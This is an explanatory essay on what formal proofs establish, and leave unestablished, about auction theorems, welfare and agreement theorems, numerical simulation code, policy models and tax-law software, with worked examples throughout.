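An auctioneer can make some of a theorem's premises true by setting the rules for who wins and what the winner pays. Nobody has to test those rules as a physicist tests a force law. But theorems about auctions also contain premises that the auctioneer can't set, about what bidders want, what they can afford and whether they cooperate with each other.

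### Three bids and a proof in four cases

Suppose a painting is worth €100 to Ann, €80 to Bob and €50 to Carol, and the seller holds a second-price auction. If all three bid what the painting is worth to them, Ann wins, pays Bob's bid of €80 and is €20 better off. Vickrey's 1961 theorem implies that no other bid could have left her better off.

Take a bidder who values the item at v, and let m be the highest bid anyone else makes. Her own bid affects whether she wins, but if she wins she pays m regardless. So there are four cases:

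- Her honest bid wins, and a different bid would also win. She pays m either way.
- Her honest bid wins, and a different bid would lose. She would give up a gain of v − m, which is at least zero.
- Her honest bid loses, and a different bid would also lose. She gets nothing either way.
- Her honest bid loses, and a different bid would win. She would pay m, which is at least v, so she can't come out ahead.

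Lange, Caminati and colleagues (2013), in *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers*, used this theorem to compare Isabelle, Mizar, Theorema and Hets, a set-up that passes statements to automated provers. Their first version of the proof had nine cases, which were tedious to formalise in Isabelle, so they rearranged it into four. They finished the proof in three of the systems. They had only the statements in Theorema, which was being rebuilt and lacked some rules of inference. The completed formal versions were about one and a half times as long as a detailed proof on paper.

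The work raised the question of what a lone bidder pays, which textbooks largely skip. With only one bidder there is no second-highest bid, so the team had to either require at least two bidders or count the missing bid as zero, in which case a lone bidder would get the painting for free.

Three systems built on different logics accepted the theorem, so the result is unlikely to be due to a bug in one of them. But all three defined a bidder's gain as value minus price for the winner and zero for a loser, so if that definition is wrong for some real auction, they all share the error.

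The theorem also doesn't guarantee that people will bid honestly. Suppose Carol bids €200 and the other two bid nothing. Carol, who values the painting least, gets it free. Neither Ann nor Bob can gain by changing only their own bid, since outbidding Carol would cost €200. Vickrey's theorem is still true, because honest bidding would have been no worse for Carol. To conclude that the painting goes to Ann, you need the further premise that bidders choose the honest bid when it is never worse.

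### What Isabelle established about auctions of several items

The Isabelle work on bundle auctions, where each winner pays what their winning costs the other bidders, has grown since 2013. Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2025), in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) Auctions*, the documentation of their Isabelle files, list the main theorems. In plain words they are:

- Any set of bids leads to exactly one outcome, with a random number settling ties.
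- The auction never gives the same item to two bidders, and never gives out an item that wasn't for sale.
- The winning bids have the highest possible total.
- Nobody pays a negative price.

The hypotheses are harmless. They require finitely many bidders, at least one item, and no duplicates in the list of items. The theorem about the highest total also requires the seller's own bids to be zero.

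Isabelle generates the software in the programming language Scala. In 2013 the team had not yet finished proving that the algorithm for choosing winners agrees with the textbook definition. The later files include theorems that connect the two, but none about `vcgpAlg`, the function behind the generated price code. According to the introduction, however, the proved properties hold for the generated code as a whole. The missing theorem would probably be easy to prove, because the price function combines parts that the files already deal with. The price function also takes the winning allocation as an input, so the program around it has to supply the right one. Caminati and colleagues warned in 2013 that such surrounding code is unverified and could introduce errors.

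Every theorem on the list would also hold for a much worse auction that chose the same winners and charged them nothing. It would still produce one outcome, give no item to two people and set no negative prices. The list doesn't include the property that made Vickrey's auction famous, that a bidder never does worse by bidding honestly. Economists have proved this on paper for auctions of several items too, but the Isabelle model starts from the bids and doesn't separately represent what the items are worth to each bidder. Somebody would have to add those values before they could state the theorem.

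### The auction that earns nothing

The team's example of a seller who gives away both items comes from Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom. The same result would be more alarming in a government sale of two radio licences. One company might bid €2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while two smaller companies each bid €2 billion for one licence. The smaller companies would win and the government would get nothing.

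All the proved properties hold here. The outcome is unique apart from the random choice of who gets which licence, each licence goes to one company, the winning bids add up to the highest possible total, and the price, which is zero, is not negative.

The example gets worse if you change it slightly:

| Situation | Winner | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies bid as above | The two smaller companies | 0 |
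| One of the smaller companies stays away | Either remaining company | €2 billion |
| A licence is worth only €0.5 billion to each smaller company, and both bid honestly | The large company | €1 billion |
| A licence is worth only €0.5 billion to each smaller company, but both bid €2 billion | The two smaller companies | 0 |

In the second row, the government earns €2 billion more because there is one fewer bidder. In the last row, the smaller companies have coordinated and each gains €0.5 billion. Neither could have done this alone. If only one of them raised its bid to €2 billion, the two would still win, but that company would pay €1.5 billion for a licence worth €0.5 billion to it. So honest bidding is the best choice for a company acting by itself, as the theory predicts. A single company that wanted both licences could get the same result by entering the auction under two names.

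Whether zero revenue is a failure depends on what the government wants. If it only wants the licences to go to whoever values them most, the first row is a success, and the €2 billion that taxpayers might have had is just a transfer. The last row fails even by that standard, because the licences are worth €1 billion to the winners and €2 billion to the loser.

A proof assistant can handle all of this. A designer could have required that the sellers' revenue never fall when a bidder joins. An attempt to prove this in Isabelle would have failed, because the first two rows of the table are a counterexample. But Isabelle can't supply that requirement if the designer hasn't thought of it.

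### What bidders have to be like

Vickrey's theorem treats each bidder's value as a fixed number that the bidder knows. That suits a painting someone wants for their own wall, but not an oil field, which would yield the same oil to any company. Suppose a field is worth €7 million, and five companies make estimates of 10, 9, 7, 5 and 4 million, which are right on average. If each company bids its estimate, the most optimistic one wins, pays the second-highest bid of €9 million and loses €2 million. With more than three bidders, the second-highest estimate tends to be too high even if nobody is biased, so a sensible company bids less than its estimate. The theorem is still true, but its formula for the bidder's gain doesn't describe this auction.

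The theorem compares one bidder's choices while everybody else's bids stay the same, so it doesn't rule out collusion. In the painting auction, Ann could pay Bob not to bid. The price would fall from €80 to €50, and they would have €30 to share.

The theorem also assumes that bidders can pay the price if they win. If Ann values the painting at €100 but has only €60, an honest bid wins at Bob's bid of €80, which she can't pay. That outcome is counted in the theorem as a gain of €20. She would do better to bid €60, and Bob would then get the painting although Ann values it more.

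The best-known evidence on these premises comes from sales of radio spectrum. Lange and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer, who blamed bad design for the low revenue from some European auctions of mobile-phone licences in 2000. Those auctions raised about €20 per inhabitant, compared with €600 in other countries. Telecoms companies' share prices fell that year, so timing probably explains part of the difference. Most of these auctions had open, rising bids, so they don't test Vickrey's theorem directly, but they do suggest how much an auction's outcome can depend on the conditions around it.

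Caminati and colleagues make the same point about their own tools, writing that the most prominent failures often happen where an auction meets its economic environment, for example when the rules let competitors threaten each other or publicly seek collusion. They also describe a sale of two licences in which the price paid for the first became the minimum price for the second. Suppose a licence is worth €3 billion to a company with no competitor and €1 billion to each of two competitors. A company can pay €2 billion for the first licence, knowing that nobody will pay that much for the second, and make €1 billion in profit. The value of a licence to a company depends on who else gets one, so no fixed number v can describe it.

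Caminati and colleagues write that preventing such failures "lies beyond the scope" of their methods, and they expected formal proof to have only a "second order effect" on auction design. That seems a fair assessment of the evidence, although errors in derivations about auctions do happen. Kaliszyk and Parsert (2018), in *Formal Microeconomic Foundations and the First Welfare Theorem*, recall that Google believed it was selling advertising through a generalised Vickrey auction until economists showed that the mechanism lacked the expected properties.

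The difference is easy to miss. Suppose two positions on a page get 100 and 90 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at €10, €8 and €2. Each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. If everyone bids honestly, the first advertiser gets the top position and gains (10 − 8) × 100 = €200. If she bids €5 instead, she drops to the other position and gains (10 − 2) × 90 = €720. Anyone who tried to prove in Isabelle that honest bidding under this rule is never worse than bidding another amount would have failed. A check of the derivation could therefore have helped, and the seller had chosen the rule and could write it down exactly.

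By 2015, Caminati, Kerber and colleagues had theorems and code for the familiar Vickrey auction. In the abstract of their paper that year, *Sound auction specification and implementation*, they wrote that they intended to verify new designs next. New designs would test the method better, since nobody had doubted the Vickrey auction.

### An invisible hand with its assumptions in the types

Kaliszyk and Parsert formalised the first welfare theorem, which applies to whole economies rather than single auctions. People often describe it as the mathematical version of Adam Smith's invisible hand. In an equilibrium, every consumer buys the best bundle of goods they can afford at the going prices, every firm makes as much profit as it can, and people use no more than is available. According to the theorem, any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, which means that nobody can become better off without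 somebody else becoming worse off.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some other possible outcome were better for one person and no worse for the rest:

- The person who prefers their new bundle couldn't have afforded it, or they would have bought it.
- Everybody else's new bundle costs at least as much as their old one.
- So the new bundles together cost more than everybody's income.
- But no possible outcome can be worth that much, because the firms were already making the largest profit they could.

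The step about everybody else needs a premise called local non-satiation, which means that whatever a person has, some slightly different bundle would please them more. Suppose Ann owns two loaves and doesn't care whether she has them, while Bob owns one and would like more. Ann has no reason to give hers up, so this is an equilibrium, but giving her loaves to Bob would help him without making her worse off.

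Kaliszyk and Parsert found that books defined this premise and others in different ways, which left it unclear whether the books' results were comparable. Some measured "slightly different" by a distance and others by membership of a small ball around the bundle. Still others assumed that people always prefer more of everything. Kaliszyk and Parsert proved in Isabelle that the first two definitions are equivalent. They also proved that a preference for more implies local non-satiation, as long as anyone who could consume a bundle could also consume a larger one. Readers therefore no longer have to work out whether two textbooks contain the same theorem.

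Kaliszyk and Parsert also found that several standard assumptions were unnecessary. Books usually require the sets of possible consumption and production to be convex, which excludes firms that become more efficient as they grow. The proof of the welfare theorem doesn't use convexity. Kaliszyk and Parsert think the books include it for their later proof that an equilibrium exists.

Removing a premise from a theorem doesn't always settle the question the premise was meant to answer. Suppose a firm turns x hours of work into x² units of output, sells each unit at a price p and pays an hourly wage w. Its profit, px² − wx, grows without limit as x increases, so there is no equilibrium. The theorem formally covers this economy, but only vacuously. Someone who wants to defend free markets in an industry with large economies of scale still has to ask whether an equilibrium exists, which is the question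 convexity was meant to answer.

Other important premises don't appear among the theorem's hypotheses. The definition of equilibrium assumes perfect competition, in which people and firms respond to prices but can't influence them, so it rules out monopolies. The absence of pollution is even easier to overlook. In the Isabelle files, satisfaction is a function `U` of type `β ⇒ δ ⇒ real`, which takes a person and that person's own bundle of goods and returns a number. Smoke from a neighbour's factory can't make anyone worse off in this model because `U` has no input for it.

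A reader can also infer too much from the conclusion. If Ann owns all three loaves and wants as much bread as possible, then leaving Bob with nothing is Pareto efficient, because any loaf he got would come from her.

### Aumann's theorem was not broken

In June 2026 Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reported that software from the start-up Axiom Math had found a gap in the foundations of a famous theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. The article also appeared as *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both headlines are misleading, because the theorem is true and has a short proof.

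Aumann's theorem concerns two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. They may disagree about how likely something is, but their disagreement can't be common knowledge. A disagreement is common knowledge if both people know of it, both know that both know of it, and so on without end.

For example, suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1. Ann knows it is 1 or 2, so she says 1/2. Bob knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so he says 1/3. Each can work out the other's answer, because Ann would have said 1/2 whatever the card, and Bob would have said 1/3 for either of the cards that Ann thinks possible.

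Still, the disagreement isn't common knowledge. Bob thinks the card might be the 3. If it were, Ann would think it might be the 4, in which case Bob would be certain. If they announce their probabilities in turn, they end up agreeing. When Bob says 1/3, Ann can rule out the 4. If the card were the 3, she would now say 0. She says 1/2 again, so Bob rules out the 3 and also moves to 1/2.

To prove the theorem in general, let p be the probability both people started with and E the event they are asked about. Each person's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, such as "low" and "high" for Ann. Let C be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and is made up of whole cells for both people. Aumann defined a fact as common knowledge if it holds everywhere in C. The rest takes three steps:

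- If it is common knowledge that Ann's probability for E is q₁, she has that probability in each of her cells in C. The average over those cells is then also q₁, so p(E | C) = q₁.
- The same reasoning for Bob gives p(E | C) = q₂.
- Both used the same p, so q₁ = q₂.

Textbooks already contained proofs of the theorem, including one in an appendix to Bonanno's *Game Theory* (2015). Axiom Math's public repository for the new work, *Agree to Disagree*, contains a Lean formalisation of the theorem and a variant about belief. The company's AI system worked on the formalisation, and people then tidied it up by hand. The title of the accompanying paper, *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally*, does not suggest that the theorem failed.

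Fortune describes the alleged gap as an assumption that Aumann stated but never proved. He didn't have to prove it if it was a premise, because the theorem is conditional on its premises. If it was an intermediate claim, the original text was incomplete and somebody needed to supply the missing argument. The definition of common knowledge is the obvious place to want more detail, because showing that "true everywhere in C" matches the everyday idea of knowing that the other knows, and so on, takes a separate argument. But leaving that argument out would be a gap in the explanation of what the theorem means, and the three steps above would still hold. Even in Fortune's account, the colleagues whom the Harvard economist Scott Kominers consulted thought the point made sense and that Aumann knew it.

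### Accounting for assumptions

The paper's subtitle is *Aumann's Theorem and Assumption Accounting in Lean*. "Assumption accounting" describes what formalisation can contribute here better than "finding a broken proof" does. If you record exactly which premises a proof uses, you may find that it needs less than people thought.

In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson reported that Kominers and a group from Axiom had formalised the proof. In the comments he asked what the work had taught anyone, since people had understood for half a century that the theorem needs a common starting probability. A reader, Michael Frank Martin, replied that the Lean version needs a weaker condition, under which the two people can start with different probabilities, p₁ and p₂, as long as p₁(E | C) = p₂(E | C).

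That is correct, but the first two steps of the proof now give p₁(E | C) = q₁ and p₂(E | C) = q₂, so the new premise is just the conclusion q₁ = q₂ written in different symbols. It is useful for showing exactly how much the proof relied on the common starting point, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether two real people will agree. You can at least argue about the stronger premise before you know what they will say about E.

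A more important assumption is built into the model's setup. A single prior, p, applies to both people in every possible state, which automatically makes it common knowledge that they share a prior. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) argues that the usual reasons for assuming a common prior show at most that people share one in the actual world, and that something similar is true of the theorem's other main assumptions. Lederman then builds models in which the assumptions hold in the actual state but are not common knowledge, and the theorem's surprising result no longer holds.

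Lederman did this accounting without Lean. An axiom audit wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the single p is part of a definition. Aaronson listed the requirements for a reader who wondered whether two people could use the theorem to settle a disagreement about tomorrow's weather. They would need a shared starting point, perfect honesty and perfect rationality, and they would have to know all that, know that they knew it, and so on. He asked how often people meet those conditions in practice.

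### EconLib and the disputes in antitrust cases

According to Fortune, the Aumann formalisation is the first public result of EconLib, Axiom's project to formalise economic theory. Axiom's founders believe it could change how American law uses that theory. Fortune also claims that almost every theorem built on Aumann's, including some behind the merger guidelines in federal antitrust cases, had rested on foundations that nobody had formally examined. But a theorem isn't doubtful just because it lacks a machine-checked proof, especially when thousands of students have seen its three-step proof.

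A proof may be fine even when people cannot formalise it in Lean, because they often get stuck when the library lacks a definition or a standard result. It is therefore too strong to say that whenever a proof cannot be formalised, it is wrong, a saying among Lean users that Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, described to Fortune.

The company seems able to formalise mathematics on a large scale. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that its AI agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. If that is feasible, formalising the derivations in an economist's expert report should not be too hard. But do the parties to an antitrust case disagree about those derivations?

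Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), often uses Lean in his own work on antitrust and has no connection with Axiom. In ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on AI, EconLib, and the Future of Economic Theory*, which reproduces his comments to Fortune, he says a Lean library for economic theory would "absolutely" be useful to him. It would let people build on each other's results. AI tools have also helped him formalise ideas that he couldn't pin down before, because he lacked a pure mathematician's training.

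He doesn't expect any of this to settle cases, because the big disputes are about which companies compete with each other and how to define the market. They "aren't about proving results in a model", and he doesn't think AI can formalise those questions yet.

How much a merger raises measured concentration depends on how the market is defined. American regulators measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. If companies with shares of a and b per cent merge, the total rises by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab, which Lean could verify at once. Suppose two chains of organic supermarkets merge. If the market is organic supermarkets, where they have 40% and 30% of sales, the total rises by 2,400 points. If the market is all supermarkets, where they have 4% and 3%, it rises by 24. The merger guidelines of 2023 treat an increase of more than 100 as significant. Both sides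 in court can therefore accept the formula and reach opposite conclusions, and they will argue about where shoppers would go if organic food became more expensive.

People can at least investigate that question with sales data. A theorem could do even less to settle Albrecht's other example, the appeal over Google's search business. He says the parties are working through an earlier decision about Microsoft and asking "what exactly the words mean".

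## What checking the code of a scientific or policy model establishes

Governments often act on numbers produced by computer programs, such as forecasts of deaths or estimates of tax revenue. People can prove theorems about programs as well as equations. But there are several steps between a theory and a program's output, and a proof can cover only some of them.

### From an equation to a number

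Suppose an epidemic starts with one case, and the number of cases I grows at a rate of 0.2 × I per day. The exact solution gives 403 cases after 30 days. Most programs can't handle continuous time, so they move forward in steps. With one-day steps, the program multiplies the number of cases by 1.2 thirty times and gets 237. With one-hour steps it gets 394. Here is what can go wrong at each layer:

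| Layer | Example of a mistake | What a proof can do |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | Growth slows because people stay at home, but the equation ignores this | Derive consequences, but not show that the equation fits the world |
| Discretisation, which replaces continuous time or space with steps | One-day steps give 237 instead of 403 | Limit the size of the error |
| Floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits of each number | 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3 | Limit the size of the error |
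| Code | The program takes 29 steps instead of 30 and gives 198 | Show that the program meets its specification |
| Compiler and processor | The compiler mistranslates the program | Cover these in separate proofs, though most projects just assume they work |
| Input data | The true growth rate is 0.25, which would give 1,808 cases | Show what follows if the data meet stated conditions |

When Oreskes and colleagues denied that anyone can verify a model of nature, they were mainly concerned with whether its equations and data match the world. A proof about code usually concerns the layers between the equations and the data.

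### A vibrating string, from the equation to the C code

Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012), in *Trusting Computations*, describe a proof that covers discretisation, rounding and code together, mostly written in the proof assistant Coq. They believed it was the first of its kind. The program is a few tens of lines of C and calculates how a string moves when it is tied down at both ends. According to the wave equation, each point of the string accelerates in proportion to how sharply the string curves there:

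∂²p/∂t² = c² ∂²p/∂x²

Here p is the displacement, t is time, x is the position along the string and c is the speed of the waves. The program uses points Δx apart and time steps of length Δt. It calculates a point's next displacement from its current and previous ones and from those of its two neighbours:

next = 2 × current − previous + a × (left − 2 × current + right), where a = (cΔt/Δx)².

The method error is the difference between the true solution of the wave equation and the exact solution of this stepped version. Boldo and colleagues proved that it is at most a constant times Δx² + Δt², so halving both steps cuts this bound to a quarter. The proof requires the true solution to be smooth and cΔt/Δx to stay below 1 by a fixed margin, so that a wave can't travel further than the next point in one time step. If it could, the next displacement would depend on parts of the string that the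 program doesn't use to calculate it.

Rounding adds another error, because each step passes its small errors on to the next. The obvious worst-case estimate starts at about 2⁻⁵³ and doubles with every step, so after 53 steps it would be as large as the displacement itself. But many of the errors cancel. Boldo and colleagues proved that after k steps the rounding error is at most

78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (k + 1)(k + 2).

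After 1,000 steps that is about 0.00000001, for a string that never moves further than 1.

A finer grid reduces the method error but needs more steps, which raises the bound on the rounding error. *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2011) calculates the combined bound for a test problem. The lowest error bound it could guarantee was about 0.02, but the actual errors were about a million times smaller. This guarantee would not be enough for an engineer who needed an accuracy of 0.001, even though the program was easily accurate enough.

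The work also exposed loose reasoning in the usual proofs on paper. Mathematicians write that an error is "of order Δx²" without saying whether the constant is the same everywhere on the string or can vary from point to point, and they switch between the two meanings without noticing. The two meanings are equivalent for a string of finite length, so the textbook result was still right.

Boldo and colleagues are clear about what they assumed:

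- *The wave equation.* They take it as their starting point. It ignores gravity, and they assume that waves travel at the same speed all along the string. The equation also has no friction, so the certified string vibrates forever, while a guitar string goes quiet within seconds.
- *A smooth solution.* They assumed that one exists.
- *A fact about Jacobi polynomials.* They had a proof on paper but thought that formalising it would take far too much work. The limit on the rounding error depends on it.
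- *Derivatives.* They added a small axiom to fill a gap in how Coq's library treats them.
- *The set-up functions.* These reserve memory and set the string's initial shape. Boldo and colleagues specified what the functions should do but did not supply or check any code for them.
- *The machine.* They assumed that the compiler and processor follow the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

Later work removed the assumptions about the smooth solution and the derivatives, leaving the polynomial fact as the only special axiom in Coq. No proof can remove the assumption that a real string obeys the wave equation, because only experiments can test it.

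The proof took several person-months and more than 16,000 lines of Coq. Because of the effort involved, Boldo and colleagues did not plan to do the same for other equations at random. Such work may be easier now. According to *EconCSLib* (2026), the best language models could write Lean well enough by early 2026 to check non-trivial research. But that claim is about theorems in research papers, and a numerical program with rounding errors could be harder to check.

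Like Smith with his factoring program, Boldo and colleagues warn about weak specifications. If the specification for a random number generator only requires it to return a number between 0 and 1, a function that always returns 0.5 satisfies it.

### Molecules and surface areas in Lean

Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs*, wrote a Lean program called LeanLJ that calculates the energy of a box of particles. Two particles at a distance r contribute

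4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶],

where ε and σ are constants for the substance. The particles attract each other when they are far apart and repel each other when they are close.

Lean can prove theorems about real numbers but can't compute with them directly. Ugwuanyi and colleagues therefore wrote each function once, in a general form, and used it with real numbers in the proofs and with floating-point numbers when running the program. Unlike the wave-equation proof, this approach doesn't cover rounding errors. It also relies on people to make sure the real-number and floating-point operations match. If one version rounded 0.5 up and the other rounded it down, Lean wouldn't report an error.

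LeanLJ adds up the energies of pairs of particles. One of the theorems proved about it is that its list of pairs has length N(N − 1)/2, which is the number of pairs that N particles form. But for three particles, a list containing the first pair three times would also have the right length, and the energy would be wrong. A comparison with known answers would probably expose such a mistake. LeanLJ matches the reference values of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for boxes of 30, 200, 400 and 800 particles.

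Tests caught a bug in an early version, which failed to read all the atoms from its input file. No theorem covered file reading. Ugwuanyi and colleagues recommend both proofs and tests, yet they write that their confidence comes from the theorems and not from agreement with the reference values. The bug suggests that they should give the tests more credit.

The same group then studied BET analysis, which uses the theory of gas molecules piling up in layers to estimate the surface area of a porous material. A chemist measures the amount of gas, n, that the material takes up at different relative pressures, p. If the theory holds, plotting p/(n(1 − p)) against p gives a straight line, and the amount of gas in a single complete layer is 1/(slope + intercept). Multiplying this amount by the area each molecule covers gives the surface area.

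Real data follow a straight line only over part of the pressure range, and somebody has to choose which part. *LeanBET* (Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 61 laboratories analysed the same measurements. For some materials, the largest answer was more than five times the smallest. The researchers who ran that study wrote BETSI, a program that tries every possible range (780 of them for 40 measurements) and picks one by fixed rules.

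LeanBET is a version of BETSI with proofs that the program tries every valid range and no others, that it finds the best-fitting line for each, and that the range it picks satisfies the rules. The two programs agree to machine precision on 18 of 19 sets of measurements. On the remaining set they differ by 0.03%, which is well below the usual experimental uncertainty, and the team doesn't know why.

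The proofs did not fully determine the calculated surface area. BETSI estimates values between measurements with a smooth curve, while an early version of LeanBET used straight lines. Both methods satisfied every specification but could lead to different surface areas, and only a comparison with BETSI revealed the discrepancy. The comparison did not show which program was closer to the true surface area. The selection rules are also conventions. One allows two estimates of a pressure to differ by up to 20%, and no theorem shows that 20% is the right limit.

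### Epidemic and climate models

Recent proofs about epidemics mostly concern equations, not the programs that forecasters run. Hulak and colleagues formalised the classical epidemic model in Isabelle but left out models that involve chance. Many programs used for policy involve chance because they simulate individual people who may or may not infect each other.

*On the Connection Between Differential Population Growth Rate and Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) reports Lean proofs of formulas for how quickly one infected population outgrows another. Suppose two variants of a virus have reproduction numbers of 1.5 and 1.1, with an average of five days between one infection and the next. A formula based on the classical model implies that the first variant becomes ten times more common relative to the second in 29 days. Another formula, based on a gap of always exactly five days, gives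 37 days. Both formulas passed Lean's check because each follows from its own premises. An epidemiologist would have to find out how the gaps actually vary to choose between them. The Lean files were not yet public, so outsiders could not rerun the check.

Climate programs are much larger, and researchers have applied formal methods to parts of them. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) cites earlier work on how parts of an ocean circulation model run at the same time, and on software for hurricane storm surges. It also cites a statistical test for the Community Earth System Model that compares new runs with a collection of accepted ones. Such a test can show that a new computer or a code change has not altered the simulated climate. But if the accepted runs were wrong, a new version with the same errors could pass.

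### The dispute over supercooled water

Chemists disagreed for years about whether a computer model of water called ST2 has two distinct liquid forms below the freezing point. *Lean for Scientists and Engineers* (Josephson, 2024), a set of course slides, lists papers from 2011, 2013 and 2016 in which David Limmer and David Chandler said no, and papers from 2014 and 2018 in which Jeremy Palmer, Pablo Debenedetti and others said yes. Josephson attributes the disagreement to a step in one simulation that violated the equipartition of energy. This made the temperature artificially high, so only one liquid appeared.

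In equilibrium, a rigid water molecule has on average as much energy from spinning as from moving through space, an example of equipartition. If somebody had tried to prove that every step of the simulation preserves this balance, the proof would have failed at the faulty step, but they would first have had to think of the requirement. A proof that the code follows its written algorithm might have succeeded if the algorithm itself contained the mistake.

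A test that ran the simulation and compared the two kinds of energy could have found the problem with less effort. Josephson cites a 2018 paper on automating such tests. Of the three disputes considered here, this one gives the best case for checking code, because both sides were asking the same question about the same model. Whether real water has two liquid forms is a separate question that depends on how closely ST2 resembles water.

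### A spreadsheet error and a debt threshold

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had grown by an average of −0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians cited the paper in support of spending cuts. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained the original spreadsheet and calculated an average of 2.2%. They found three main causes for the difference:

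- *The spreadsheet error.* A formula for the average stopped five rows too early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- *Excluded years.* The calculation left out some early post-war years of high debt in Australia, Canada and New Zealand.
- *Weighting.* Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's high-debt years first and then gave every country equal weight. Their critics gave every year equal weight.

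One can recalculate the average from the country figures in the critique, with each of these switched on or off:

| What the calculation includes | Average growth at high debt |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years and equal weight | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a mistyped figure for New Zealand | −0.1% |

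Each of the three has a small effect on its own, but the exclusions and the weighting together have a large one because of New Zealand. Its economy grew by an average of 2.6% in its five high-debt years, but the exclusions left only 1951, when it shrank by 7.6%. With equal weight for each country, that one year counted as much as 19 years of high debt in Britain, where growth averaged 2.4%. The spreadsheet error then removed Belgium and lowered the average by another 0.3 points, out of a total gap of 2.3 points.

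Only the spreadsheet error is clearly a mistake in the derivation. Checking the spreadsheet against the specification "average all the countries in the table" would have exposed it. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged that error but defended their weighting and denied leaving out data selectively. Their weighting is defensible, since 19 consecutive years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. A proof assistant would accept either weighting as long as the author stated which one was used.

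A specification could also have required the calculation to include every year with figures, and a checker would then have flagged the missing years. But neither average shows that debt slows growth. Slow growth can also raise debt as a share of GDP, and even a spreadsheet with no errors can't show which caused the other.

### The Imperial College epidemic model

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published a report estimating that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. The estimate assumed that the basic reproduction number was 2.4 and that 0.9% of infected people would die. The report influenced Britain's decision to impose a lockdown, and critics attacked both the assumptions and the program used to produce the estimate.

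Critics of the program complained that it contained thousands of lines of poorly documented code. They also found that two runs with the same settings and the same random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices) could give different results. Its defenders replied that the model involves chance anyway and that researchers average many runs. That is a fair answer if the differences are small and random, but they also make real bugs harder to spot. A specification requiring the same seed to give the same result would have exposed this.

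Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the code after its release and got results close to those in the report, most of them within 5%. This suggests that the team had reported its output honestly and that the quirks in the code had little effect on the main results. It doesn't show that the code was correct, because a bug usually produces the same wrong answer for everyone who runs it.

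Other researchers examined the inputs. A team at the University of Edinburgh concluded that the model would have forecast the British epidemic well with a reproduction number of about 3.5. After four rounds of infection, one case leads to about 33 new ones if the number is 2.4 and about 150 if it is 3.5. Another group varied the model's 940 parameters and found that 19 mattered most. Uncertainty about those inputs could grow by up to 300% in the results.

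A proof that the program was correct would have answered most of the complaints about the code, and it might have prevented some of the argument in the spring of 2020. It would not have tested whether the reproduction number of 2.4 used in the model was right. Nor would it have shown how many people would stay at home without an order. The estimate of 510,000 deaths assumed that nobody would change their behaviour.

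### When the premises are a statute

Programs that calculate taxes and benefits are different because a legislature has written down what they should do. If the law sets a tax allowance at $250,000, for example, nobody has to test that figure by experiment. *Catala* (2021) introduced a programming language for translating such laws into code and evaluated it on sections of the US Internal Revenue Code and the calculation of French family benefits.

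Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in others. Catala keeps this structure. A rule has a base case and a list of exceptions, and the program handles them as follows:

- If no exception applies, the program uses the base case, as long as its own conditions hold.
- If one exception applies, it replaces the base case.
- If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict.

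For example, American law lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from income tax. The limit rises to $500,000 for married couples who file together and meet certain conditions. The statute states the rule for couples as an exception, and a programmer can do the same without rewriting the general rule.

Catala's compiler turns these rules into ordinary code, and its designers used the proof assistant F* to prove that the method of translation is correct. The proof doesn't show that the Catala version of the law matches the statute, so lawyers and programmers work through the text together, with each piece of code next to the passage it implements.

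The team found a bug in the French government's official implementation of family benefits. Lawyers can consult the statute when two benefit calculators disagree, although it may be ambiguous, whereas modellers may have to wait for data to find out which of two conflicting epidemic models was closer. A conflict between exceptions may also be a flaw in the law itself, which a programmer has no authority to fix.

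Someone still has to supply the program with the facts. To qualify for the allowance, a seller must normally have owned the house and used it as a main home for at least two of the previous five years. The program can add up the dates correctly, but a seller who divided her time between two houses may disagree with the tax office about which was her main home.

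## Whether the formal statement says what the argument says

Catala's users keep each piece of code next to the passage of law it implements, so that a lawyer can compare the two. Formalising a research paper creates a similar need to compare the formal statement with the paper's claim. If the two differ, the kernel may accept a proof of something that nobody asserted.

### Thirty-six statements and 142,948 lines

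*EconCSLib* describes how Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech used AI agents to formalise papers on auctions, voting, rating systems and similar subjects. By 2 July 2026 the agents had fully formalised 20 papers, 14 of them his own, and partly formalised four others. Garg had written none of the 986,391 lines of Lean in the repository.

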